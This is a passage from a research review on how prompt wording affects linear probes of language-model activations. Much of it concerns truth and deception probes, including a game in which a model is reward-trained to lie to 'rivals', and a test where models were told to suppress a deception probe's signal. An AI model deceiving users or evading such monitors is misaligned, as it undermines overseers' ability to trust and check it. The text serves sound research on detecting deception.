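Pecher and colleagues conclude that the problem arises in the final layers, where probe accuracy fell towards chance. This part of the evidence is doubtful, because a model computes next-word probabilities by rescaling the last layer's activation at the last token and applying a linear map. If the probes read that token, a linear probe there should do about as well as the model, which scored 85.4% on film reviews with full instructions. A fall to chance would then suggest a fault in how the probes were trained, not information missing from the activations.

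### Stability that the architecture guarantees

Some of the stability that researchers could report in support of this view follows automatically from model architecture. All the models discussed so far under this view are decoder-only, and their masked attention prevents an instruction placed after a text from altering the text's activations. A probe that reads the text tokens therefore gives the same output for every instruction, at every layer. This would be true even of an untrained model with random weights, so it is not evidence that a trained model encodes content steadily.

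The guarantee applies when Waldis and colleagues put the text first. That arrangement is in effect a control with no instruction, since the text tokens have no access to one. Comparing it with the instruction-first arrangement shows that putting an instruction before the text hardly changes how well a probe can do. But this comparison doesn't test the effect of rewording the instruction, because it only varies the instruction's position.

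Waldis and colleagues came closer to testing phrasing when they replaced the instruction before the text with an irrelevant one, asking whether the text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times. Probe accuracy for the original task fell by 2.0 points at the text tokens and 10.0 points at the answer tokens. This drastic change of instruction had a small but nonzero effect at the text tokens.

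Jang and colleagues avoid the problem by reading a token that comes after the instruction, where nothing guarantees stability. A researcher could also put the text first and probe only its tokens, so that changing the instruction cannot affect the reading. But the probe would then miss whatever the model computes after the request, which in Jang and colleagues' experiments was the difference between 0.741 and 0.812.

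### Equal accuracy from different directions

Waldis et al. and Pecher et al. both rely on refitted probes. If a refitted probe is equally accurate under two instructions, the information is available under both, but it may lie along different directions, and the refitted probe's accuracy alone would not reveal that change. Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions is an extreme case. Under the negated question, a refitted direction had an AUROC of 0.867, slightly higher than under the ordinary question, while the frozen direction had an AUROC of 0.174.

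Waldis and colleagues also told the models to swap "yes" and "no", which reduced the accuracy of the answers by up to 20.9 points but hardly changed probe accuracy at either the text or the answer tokens. They interpret this as stable knowledge that the models apply inconsistently. But the experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest that the form of the information near the output may still have changed a great deal.

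Frozen probes hold up better under ordinary rewording. Jang and colleagues applied their direction to five new instruction wordings unrelated to the original ten. Under the ordinary question, it scored 0.810, compared with 0.814 for a direction refitted to the new wordings. The paper doesn't include the wordings, so it is hard to judge how much they differ in style. But on this evidence, rewording that doesn't change what "Yes" means has almost no effect on the probe, even at the last layer.

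### Evidence that instructions change the text's activations

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, expected a task-relevant instruction to improve a model's representation of a text. They used 26 templates: five for each of four tasks, five of random words, and one that left the text unchanged. They then trained probes on activations from the last layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, averaged over tokens.

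The templates changed probe accuracy, but not consistently according to relevance. On toxic comments and film reviews, any template, including the random words, generally improved accuracy with BERT, while accuracy with GPT-2 got worse. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also ran the template and the text through BERT separately and averaged the results. The differences between templates then disappeared, with probe scores between 60.47 and 60.49 at the last layer. They had to disappear, because adding the same vector to every example doesn't help a linear probe separate them. A fixed template can therefore change probe accuracy only by interacting with the text inside the model.

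This contradicts a strict version of the view, in which instructions leave the encoding of a text untouched, but it is compatible with a weaker version. On a related measure of how well the activations separate the classes, no group of templates changed the average score by more than 0.7 points. The three models are small and old, and none had instruction tuning. BERT and RoBERTa let every token receive information from both earlier and later tokens, so their results may not carry over to decoder-only models.

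Larger changes to the prompt can cause more serious failures. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The probes were 85–90% accurate on the dataset they were trained on, but their accuracy varied widely across other datasets. At one layer they did well on equations with missing variables, but they did badly on questions about whether the model knew a celebrity's age. These datasets differ in subject matter, wording and what makes a question answerable, so the failures can't be attributed to wording alone. But they show that high accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence of a general representation.

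### Which prompts the evidence covers

None of these five studies tests politeness. They vary where the instruction appears, how fully it describes the task, what the reply symbols mean, or which dataset the text comes from. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy use both questions ("Is this a toxic comment?") and commands ("Check for toxicity") but don't compare them. Rewording had a small effect in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, so "please" seems unlikely to have a large effect on a judgment of correctness.

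The view also depends on separating the content from the instruction. This is easy when the content is the sentiment of a review or the correctness of an answer, because the text stays fixed while the instruction changes. It is much harder for evaluation awareness, where the content is in Noël's wrappers, so there is no fixed text whose activations should stay the same. Deception probes have the same problem when their training examples differ only in an instruction to lie. Steady encoding of film reviews is therefore weak evidence against the sceptics' doubts about the probes that matter most to safety researchers.

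## Third view: politeness and mood are part of what is said

The third view holds that wording is part of a prompt's content. A polite question and a blunt command mean different things, so a model that represents them differently isn't making an error, and a researcher who removes the difference as mere style also removes part of the prompt's meaning. The first two views treat wording as separate from content. Sceptics think wording contaminates the probe, and optimists think it mostly affects the answer.

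### Why a model would represent tone

"Could you move your car?" and "Move your car" ask for the same action, but the question leaves the driver some room to refuse, while the command suggests that the speaker is angry or has the authority to insist. People reply to the two differently. A language model learns to predict what people write, including their replies, so the difference in wording helps it predict those replies.

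Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, makes the same point about written instructions. "NEVER do X" and "X: disabled" can convey the same rule, but Mason treats the first as an exercise of authority and the second as a statement of fact.

"Please" makes "Pass the salt, please" courteous and "Will you please be quiet" impatient. If a model represents this difference, the effect of "please" depends on the rest of the sentence, and subtracting a fixed vector can't remove it. The simple algebra of difference-of-means directions doesn't account for this dependence. It treats an activation as a content part plus a wording part, which would let a researcher estimate the contribution of "please" once and subtract it everywhere.

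### Different intents behind the same message

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides the best evidence that models represent what a speaker is doing. In its main experiment, someone shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and differ only in an earlier clause, where the sender either expresses pride in the birdhouse or asks to hear its flaws. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, spread them over 60 objects, and recorded the activation just before the model's reply.

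Because the endings are identical, a probe can't succeed from the last words alone. But attention can still bring in words from the earlier clause, so a probe could succeed by recognising "proud" or "blunt". Kwon therefore trained the probes on seven of the eight pairs of phrasings and tested them on the eighth. A baseline classifier given only word counts scored 0.48 on this test, about the same as guessing. The probes reached 1.00 accuracy at their best layer in Qwen2.5-3B, and did equally well in five other models from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families. They reached 0.99 in two models that had not been instruction-tuned, which fits the idea that models learn about intent from predicting text.

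The word-count baseline rules out individual words as an explanation, but not grammar. All the requests for criticism contain a command, such as "Be blunt", and none of the messages that seek recognition do. A probe that detects sentence mood could therefore pass the test on new phrasings. A word counter would miss the pattern because commands share a grammatical form rather than a vocabulary.

Kwon addressed this with a variant in which both versions contain an explicit request. The sender now asks for recognition with clauses such as "please just celebrate this with me". The best accuracy in each of four models was between 0.955 and 1.00, so the presence of a command can't explain the result. Politeness might still explain part of it. The two requests for recognition that Kwon quotes contain "please" and "do me a favor", while the request for criticism starts with "be blunt". The word-count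 baseline rose to 0.69 in this variant. Kwon attributes the rise to the different vocabulary of celebration and criticism, but courtesy words could have contributed.

### Intent and warmth

In a harder test, Kwon left the intent unstated. The sender says the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it is going in a portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. Probes identified the intent with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy in the six models. The word-count baseline reached 0.65, partly because a present for one's mother is a warmer subject than a portfolio, and the probes could have been detecting this warmth.

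Kwon wrote messages that gave recognition or criticism in a warm or neutral context, covering all four combinations. A probe trained to tell recognition from criticism was always right when the training and test messages had the same warmth. When Kwon trained the probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy fell to 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave accuracies of 0.75 to 0.80.

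Kwon concludes that the models represent intent and warmth separately. The transfer results support this for Qwen, where most of the signal remains when warmth changes, but Llama's 0.63 is weak support. Kwon also reports that the probe directions for intent and warmth are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.16. This adds little support, because two probes trained on a few examples in a space of thousands of dimensions can have nearly perpendicular weights even if they respond to the same property.

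The incomplete transfer counts somewhat against Kwon's conclusion and is what we would expect if the third view were right. If tone were separable from intent, a probe that is perfect on warm messages should be nearly perfect on neutral ones. The drop suggests that how a model represents a sender's wish depends partly on the tone of the message.

Accuracies were lower, at 0.71 to 0.86, for a separate contrast between people who want someone to listen to their problem and people who want it solved. The word-count baseline was 0.57. These people also don't state their intent, and this time their vocabulary is only a weak clue to it.

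### Acting on the intent

The models don't always act on the intent a probe can find. Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback in 35% of its replies to people who wanted recognition. Three of the six models had a similar problem, and the other three mostly responded as the sender wanted.

Kwon then took a direction from a probe and added it to Qwen2.5-3B's activations while the model wrote its reply. The share of replies without unwanted feedback rose from 65% to 98%. This suggests the model can use the information, but there is only weak evidence that the effect is specific to intent. Reversing the direction changed the number of replies with feedback by 14 out of 24, while the most effective of 48 random directions of the same size changed it by 13.

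Adding the direction also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. In one Qwen model, the share of replies to these senders that contained criticism fell from 77% to 7%. Kwon attributes this to the added intent overriding the request. A direction that only discouraged feedback would have had the same effect, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Telling a model what to think about

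Instructions can also change what a model represents while it writes a fixed text. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a given sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and nothing else. The prompt also told the model either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. The sentence is the same in both cases, and Lindsey compared the activations on its tokens.

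To measure how strongly a model represented aquariums, Lindsey took its activation just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Lindsey then computed the cosine between the resulting direction and the model's activations on the sentence. In every model, this cosine was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but even then it was slightly above the baseline.

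The word appears in both prompts, so its presence can't explain the gap. Positive and negative phrasing isn't enough to explain it either, because the gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt only mentioned the word in an affirmative or negative phrase. Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, had very similar results to the direct instructions.

A 2026 replication found the same pattern in 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gap generally appeared in the second half of the layers and had no clear relationship with model size. It was again much smaller for mentions such as "I often think about aquariums". Since even the smallest models had the gap, a simple mechanism seems more likely than sophisticated self-control. For example, Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark the word as worth attending to, so that attention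 carries more information about it into later tokens.

The replication also tested the limits of this effect. Two Qwen3 models instructed to give wrong answers on purpose were also told that a probe was looking for deception and that they should suppress the signal. The probe's score did not fall.

These experiments support one part of the third view. A probe for aquariums gives different readings on the same sentence under the two instructions. The readings should differ, because the model has different things to represent, and averaging the difference away as prompt noise would discard a real effect. But "don't" reverses the literal request rather than changing its style, so the result doesn't establish that models represent a polite request differently from a blunt request for the same thing.

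### What is known about sentence mood

Most of the direct evidence on mood concerns behaviour. In an early controlled experiment reported in *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote ten prompts for each task in three parallel versions, as a question ("Do you find this movie review positive?"), a statement ("You find this movie review positive") and a command ("Tell me if you find this movie review positive"). They tested five models of that period on six datasets and measured only the accuracy of the answers. The table gives some of their average accuracies, in per cent, for two sets of film reviews.

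| Model | Reviews | Statement | Question | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | SST-2 | 65.0 | 88.0 | 76.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | IMDB | 71.9 | 58.4 | 74.1 |
| OPT-IML 1.3B | SST-2 | 64.3 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| OPT-IML 30B | IMDB | 71.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 |
| LLaMA 30B | SST-2 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 83.7 |

Questions and commands usually did better than statements, but neither consistently beat the other. In the first two rows, the model, task and prompts are the same, yet questions are the best choice for one set of reviews and the worst for the other. The effect of mood evidently depends on the text that comes with the prompt.

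Leidinger and colleagues describe their prompts as semantically equivalent, but the third view gives good reason to doubt this. Changing the question to "You find this movie review positive" turns it into an assertion, which could push a model towards "yes" even though all the prompts end by offering a choice between yes and no. They also compared verbs such as "can", "might" and "must". "Must you find this movie review positive?" is an odd complaint about the reader's judgment, so its meaning differs from that of the original question. Some of the sensitivity to grammar they measured may therefore be sensitivity to meaning.

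### Commands in different languages

Mason tested whether commands have the same force in different languages, using the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks, had Gemini Flash 2.0 translate them into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and tested how well four models followed 22 of the instructions. Users' messages stayed in English. This experiment also measured only behaviour.

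With the English prompt, removing any one of the 22 blocks made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow the instructions less well overall. With the Spanish prompt, removing a block more often helped. Across pairs of blocks, the average change in the score was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. Mason then rewrote three of the Spanish commands as statements. For example, a command to use certain tools very frequently became "Frequency of use: very high" in Spanish. After these changes, the Spanish average moved to −0.055. Mason concludes that stacked commands reinforce each other in English but compete in Spanish, because the two languages have different conventions about authority.

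The evidence is too slight for this conclusion. The Spanish average is close to zero, which suggests that the blocks barely helped, not that they competed. Mason ran each test only three times, used a single model for this comparison, and didn't test whether the difference between the languages was statistically reliable. No native speaker checked the translations. The rewriting also replaced whole sentences with labels and values, so the change could have come from layout instead of mood.

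A related experiment across all four models has the same weakness. Mason rewrote one instruction about saving code as a list of disabled and required items, and the variance in its score between languages fell by 81%. None of the 21 unchanged instructions had an equally large drop, which gives a p-value of 0.045. A second rewrite, in a compact bracketed layout, reduced the variance by 38%, which was not statistically significant. Mason also reports that "procedural" instructions vary 2.9 times as much between languages as "declarative" ones, but the declarative group includes plain commands such as "Do X", so the comparison is about complexity rather than mood.

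### Politeness and rudeness

The largest of these experiments on politeness is also behavioural. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) introduced a corpus called PLUM, with 100 prompts per language at each of five levels of politeness in English, Hindi and Spanish. The researchers gave each prompt to five models with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, and scored the 22,500 replies. The table shows their published scores averaged over the five models.

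| Kind of prompt | Example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand…" | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but could you…" | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Challenging | "Seriously? You don't already know…" | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand…" | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
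| Plain command | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

Mehta and colleagues report that polite prompts improve the quality of replies by up to 11%. Their English averages don't support this, since plain commands score highest and friendly requests lowest. The closest figure to 11% in their English results is a 10.6% difference for Llama 3 between a polite and a rude earlier conversation, which is not an effect of the prompt's own tone.

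The score is a rough guide to quality because it averages eight automatic measures, including readability, conciseness and freedom from toxic language, and none measures correctness. The readability formula is meant for English, so score differences between the languages are hard to interpret.

Politeness and mood also vary together in the example prompts. The polite ones are questions and the plain one is a command, so we could not tell whether courtesy or grammar caused even a large difference between them. A researcher who trained a politeness probe on the corpus would have the same problem.

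### Following a single added word through the network

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the models. They took 900 questions about science, arithmetic and academic subjects and added one word to the end of each. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or insulting, with three levels of severity. When the models had to answer in a single token, polite words lowered accuracy in five of the seven models, and random words lowered it in all seven. Random words lowered accuracy more than polite ones did in six of the seven. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

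They then traced how internal features contributed to the answers in three small open models, using a substitute network whose units are easier to interpret. They labeled features "variant" if their activity changed most from one added word to another, and "core" if it changed least. On the science questions, the average activity of the variant features rose by 108% after a polite word, 155% after a random word and 163% after strong profanity.

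Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that hostile wording diverts the model from stable reasoning towards features sensitive to phrasing. This is doubtful because random words such as "banana" had almost as large an effect as profanity. Some increase was also likely from the start, since the researchers chose the variant features for their sensitivity to the added word.

The examples of the most active features are more informative. After "please" or "kindly", the top feature was one for those words, and after "banana" it was one for "banana". The models clearly register a politeness marker internally. But a stray "kindly" at the end of an exam question hardly works as a courtesy, so the experiment can't show whether the models represent it as a social signal or just as another word.

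### Meaningful wording can still be a confound

The third view is plausible as a claim about models. Kwon's experiments make it likely that models represent what a sender wants, and tone is often good evidence of that. But if a probe trained to distinguish polite moral questions from blunt non-moral commands reads politeness, the researcher is wrong to report a representation of morality, even though the model has represented politeness correctly. The layer at which the probe first succeeds also isn't evidence of where moral content becomes readable.

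Kwon's own method follows this principle by varying warmth and the desire for praise independently. Warmth is a reasonable clue to whether someone wants praise, so Kwon could have argued that it is part of the intent, but would then have missed that the Llama probe transferred poorly.

Tone is hardest to separate from a concept when it is legitimate evidence for that concept. A model can sensibly infer from exam-like phrasing that it is being tested, and removing every such cue would leave it little to recognise. But homework pasted in by a student also has exam-like phrasing, and a probe that gives it a high score may be detecting only the phrasing. Before claiming that a probe detects awareness of being tested, a researcher needs to try it on tests that don't sound like exams and on ordinary requests that do.

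## Does wording change the activations or the probe?

Suppose probing works well on one phrasing of a prompt and badly on another. The new phrasing may have changed the model's activations. Or the researcher may have trained a new probe for the new phrasing that measures something else. In the second case, the model may represent the content as it did before.

A linear probe scores an activation x by taking its dot product with the probe's weights w. If a researcher trains one probe per wording, the scores of the same item under the two wordings differ by

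w₂·x₂ − w₁·x₁ = w₁·(x₂ − x₁) + (w₂ − w₁)·x₂

The first term on the right comes from the change in activations and the second from the change in the probe. The second term is zero if the probe is frozen, and the first is zero if different probes are applied to the same activations. When the probe is refit for each wording, both terms can be nonzero, and the total isn't enough to determine the size of each.

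### The secret-bit game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game to study what a truth probe measures in a model that lies. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model replies with one of two letters defined in the prompt. The letters and their meanings are redrawn for every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

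Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. He then trained a probe on ally trials only, to recover the secret bit from the activation just before the reply, and tested it on rival trials. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which means it still separated the two bit values almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. A researcher could easily conclude from the low score that the model had learned to hide the truth.

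The training data don't support this conclusion. On ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game prescribes, so labelling the trials by either one produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. If the model makes no mistakes, labelling by the answer it actually gives also produces that probe.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit. A pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly by the truth therefore counts as wrong by the prescribed answer, and the reverse. Ignoring ties,

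AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

With an AUROC of 0.006, the probe ranks 6 of every 1,000 pairs correctly by the truth and the other 994 correctly by the prescribed answer. It is therefore a nearly perfect probe of the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.994. Because of how the examples are labeled, the two AUROCs would add up to 1 even if the probe's scores were random, so this isn't evidence about the model. It only shows that an AUROC near zero doesn't mean the truth has disappeared from the activations.

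### Training on allies and rivals together

Adding rival trials to the training set, labelled with the true bit, distinguishes between the two interpretations. A probe that follows the prescribed answer would get all of these added trials wrong. Trained on both ally and rival trials, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out rival trials in all three runs. Jayabahu repeated the comparison with other training recipes and with Llama and Qwen models. Whenever the model lied to almost every rival, the probe trained on allies alone scored at most 0.056 and the probe trained on both scored 1.000.

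The second probe also had more training examples, 700 compared with about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare the probes using equal numbers. Extra ally trials could not have separated the two labels, so the larger training set is unlikely to be the main reason for such a large gain. But the experiment doesn't measure how much the extra data contributed.

A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit. The probe may be detecting a retained copy of the "1" in the prompt, which would be little evidence of what the model believes. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial again reached 1.000, this time in a Gemma model that had been told, but not trained, to deceive rivals. However, this model lied to only 54.5% of rivals and gave 73.3% of allies the right answer. Three attempts to train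 a model by reward on this version failed, so the result for a model that lies reliably covers only bits that the prompt states.

Aliasing doesn't always reverse the score. Two models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. The ally trials don't determine what the probe will track elsewhere, and the outcome varies from model to model.

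This matters for lie detectors, which researchers often train on one kind of lie and apply to another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes and two other detectors on 31 open models that had been prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. We can't tell from that drop alone whether training changed how the models represent truth or whether the probes were already measuring something else. Training a probe on labelled lies from the new models would help distinguish these explanations, but there are no such labels for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

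### The same ambiguity with "not"

Negation causes a similar problem in ordinary sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes, which were small neural networks, correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts, a topic they weren't trained on, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was only 37–41%.

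Few of the training statements contained a negation, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the words belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together both in the true statement and in its false negation. A probe that detected only this and was 82% accurate on the facts would be about 18% accurate on their negations. The real probes did better on the negations, so they probably responded to a mixture of features.

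Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a more hopeful explanation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

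x = m + t·g + t·p·q

Here m is the average activation for the statement's dataset, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction q points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always 1 and the difference-of-means direction is proportional to g + q. In negated statements, true and false activations differ by 2(g − q). The probe's average scores for them therefore differ by

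(g + q)·2(g − q) = 2(|g|² − |q|²)

If g and q are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If q is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g.

On LLaMA-3 8B, the direction g had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements on topics left out of training, while the direction q had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Classifiers built on g also worked on German translations and on sentences joined with "and" or "or". So the model has a fairly general representation of truth, which the earlier probes had mixed with grammar.

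The term t·p·q is an interaction between truth and grammar, so subtracting a fixed vector for "not" would not remove it. This may be why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training data helped so little. They added negations on only one topic, while Bürger and colleagues balanced affirmative and negated statements across all their training topics. But the two teams used different models, layers and types of probe, so the balance may not be the only reason their results differed.

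### Fourteen wordings of a rule about rivals

Jayabahu also tested the effect of wording directly, by writing 15 versions of a system-prompt rule that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals. The reference version told the model to lie by reporting the opposite value. The other 14 ranged from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a strict order to lie every time. The model's weights stayed the same. In this version of the game, the model replied with just a digit.

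For each of the 14 wordings, Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally trials and applied a frozen probe from the reference wording. He scored both at the final layer, on the same held-out rival trials. The new probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The table shows results for three of the wordings.

| Rule about rivals | Rival trials with a lie | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
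|---|---|---|---|
| Consider whether revealing the value is wise | 3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Give the other value to protect the true one | 86% | 0.471 | 0.989 |
| Always lie, on every request, without exception | 80% | 0.080 | 0.986 |

A researcher who had only the refitted probes might report that strict orders to lie reverse the model's representation of truth. But the frozen probe shows that the true bit is still readable in nearly the same way. Ordinary validation would not have revealed the mistake, because both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under the strictest wording.

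Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread either. Jayabahu compared 12 pairs of wordings that produced lying rates within five percentage points of each other. The median difference within a pair was 0.335 for the refitted scores and 0.025 for the frozen scores, which were available for ten pairs.

The activations did change with the wording, however. In a separate comparison on 400 matched trials per wording, the final-layer activation moved from its value under the reference wording by an average of 24% of its length on ally trials and 36% on rival trials. Some of this shift may be due to the rule's length, which ranged from 159 to 392 characters.

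A movement this large can still leave the frozen probe's AUROC almost unchanged. Movement at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't change the score. Movement that is the same on every trial shifts all the scores equally, which preserves their ranking but can push some across a fixed cut-off between the labels. This may be why the frozen probe's accuracy on ally trials, which ranged from 79% to 100%, was less steady than its AUROC on rival trials.

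Wording changed both the activations and the probe, and the two changes are connected. The weights, labels and training procedure were the same for every wording, so apart from chance differences in the sampled trials, the refitted probes could differ only because their training activations differed. Because many directions separate the ally trials perfectly, a moderate change in the activations can lead the fitting procedure to one that fails on rivals, even though a good direction still exists.

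The test covers one model, one game and one frozen probe. If Jayabahu had frozen the probe from the strictest wording, it might have ranked the trials in reverse under many of the other wordings. The wordings also differ in content as well as style, since a hint and a strict order are different instructions. Jayabahu tried to isolate phrasing by removing the negations from the strictest rule and padding the reference rule to about the same length. Under these versions the model lied to 56–59% of rivals instead of 80%, so he couldn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the change in behaviour.

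### A case where the frozen probe fails

A frozen probe isn't always more reliable than a refitted one. Jayabahu took a probe trained on both allies and rivals in the game with a stated bit and applied it unchanged to the version where the model has to infer the bit. On the reward-trained Gemma model, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. The two sets of scores come from different selections of trials, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

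A researcher who used only the frozen probe would have concluded that the inferred bit was missing or reversed in the activations. The refitted probe shows that the bit was there, along a different direction. The frozen probe's failure also suggests that the original direction was partly specific to bits stated in the prompt.

### Different probes on the same examples

Natarajan and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when only the probe changes. They trained 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. Because they scored all the probes on the same examples, the activations being scored at any one layer don't depend on the training instructions, and the 70.6% reflects differences between the probes. It doesn't measure how much rewording a prompt changes a monitored model's activations.

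The 70.6% also doesn't measure the effect of phrasing alone, because it is a single figure for the choice of instructions, which differed in both meaning and style. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 23 pairs of instructions that target particular behaviours, such as exaggerating or forging evidence, and 34 that express a general contrast between honesty and deception in different ways. "Always tell the truth" and "Your commitment is to truthfulness and accuracy" both come from the second group.

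Some of the behaviour-specific instructions led to very similar probes. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues also generated a set of test examples for each of 16 types of deception. The probe for the matching type was among the best three on 8 of the 16 sets, compared with about 3 sets expected by chance. This gives some support to their claim that the probes detect different kinds of deceptive intent, although many of the probes evidently share a more general signal.

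The labels are ambiguous here too. In these training pairs, the label records whether the prompt contained the honest or the deceptive instruction, which may differ from whether a model given that instruction would lie. In his own game, Jayabahu calculated how often the two labels agree on rival trials when each instruction appears equally often:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive one]

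Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of rival trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so its behavior matched the instruction 78.5% of the time. If a model always obeyed both instructions, the two would always match, and the data couldn't distinguish a probe that detects lies from one that detects the instruction to lie.

Jayabahu then wrote five differently worded pairs of instructions for Gemma-2-9B. He trained a probe on four pairs and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each pair in turn. At the final layer, the probes identified which instruction was present with AUROCs between 0.867 and 1.000. This doesn't show that they detected lies, because the model sometimes told a rival the truth even under the deceptive instruction. For two of the held-out wordings, it did so often enough to test whether a probe could distinguish the lies from the truthful answers, and the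 AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

The difference between 0.607 and 0.080 is again hard to interpret because both the training wordings and the test wording changed. It could come from either the activations or the probes.

### Crossing probes with wordings

Researchers can separate wording's effect on the activations from its effect on the probe by applying every probe to the activations from every wording. For the reference rule and the strictest rule, this makes four combinations of probe and activations, and Jayabahu reports results for three of them.

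| Probe trained under | Tested under the reference rule | Tested under the strictest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rule | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Strictest rule | not reported | 0.080 |

Refitting the probe for each wording gives only the diagonal scores, 0.998 and 0.080. Changing the wording with the probe fixed (top row) lowers the score by just 0.012, while changing the probe with the activations fixed (right-hand column) lowers it by 0.906. The missing score would show whether the second probe ranks trials in reverse under both rules or only under the strict one.

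A convincing test of wording would report results for a frozen probe and a refitted probe on the same test items in several new wordings. The frozen probe would be trained on other wordings, and the refitted probe on separate items in each new wording. Both would need training examples in which the competing labels, such as truth and the prescribed answer, differ. Otherwise, both probes could measure the wrong thing even if they agreed perfectly.

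If the frozen and refitted probes both score well, the content is still readable along much the same direction after the rewording. Jang and colleagues found this for five new phrasings of their correctness question. If only the refitted probe scores well, the content is still readable but the old direction no longer fits, as happened when they negated the question for Qwen2.5-14B. If only the frozen probe scores well, as under Jayabahu's strictest rule, the refitting went wrong. If both score poorly, the result is hardest to interpret, because the content may be absent or present in a form that neither linear probe can read.

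## Does a measured depth survive a change of wording?

Measured depth is usually more sensitive to wording than peak accuracy is. Depth is the layer where a probe's accuracy peaks, so when accuracy is nearly the same across many layers, a tiny change in accuracy can move the peak a long way.

### One flat curve, two peaks

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at every layer of a 20-layer model and tests each probe on 400 prompts. Accuracy rises through 50, 56, 63, 70, 77, 83 and 88% over the first seven layers, stays near 90% from layer 8 to layer 17, and is 89, 88 and 87% in the last three. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for layers 8 to 17. The second row differs from the first only at layer 9, where the probe classifies two more prompts correctly, which raises its accuracy by half a percentage point.

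| Layer | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90.00 | 90.25 | 90.00 | 89.75 | 90.00 | 90.25 | 90.00 | 89.75 | 90.25 | 90.50 |
| After | 90.00 | 90.75 | 90.00 | 89.75 | 90.00 | 90.25 | 90.00 | 89.75 | 90.25 | 90.50 |

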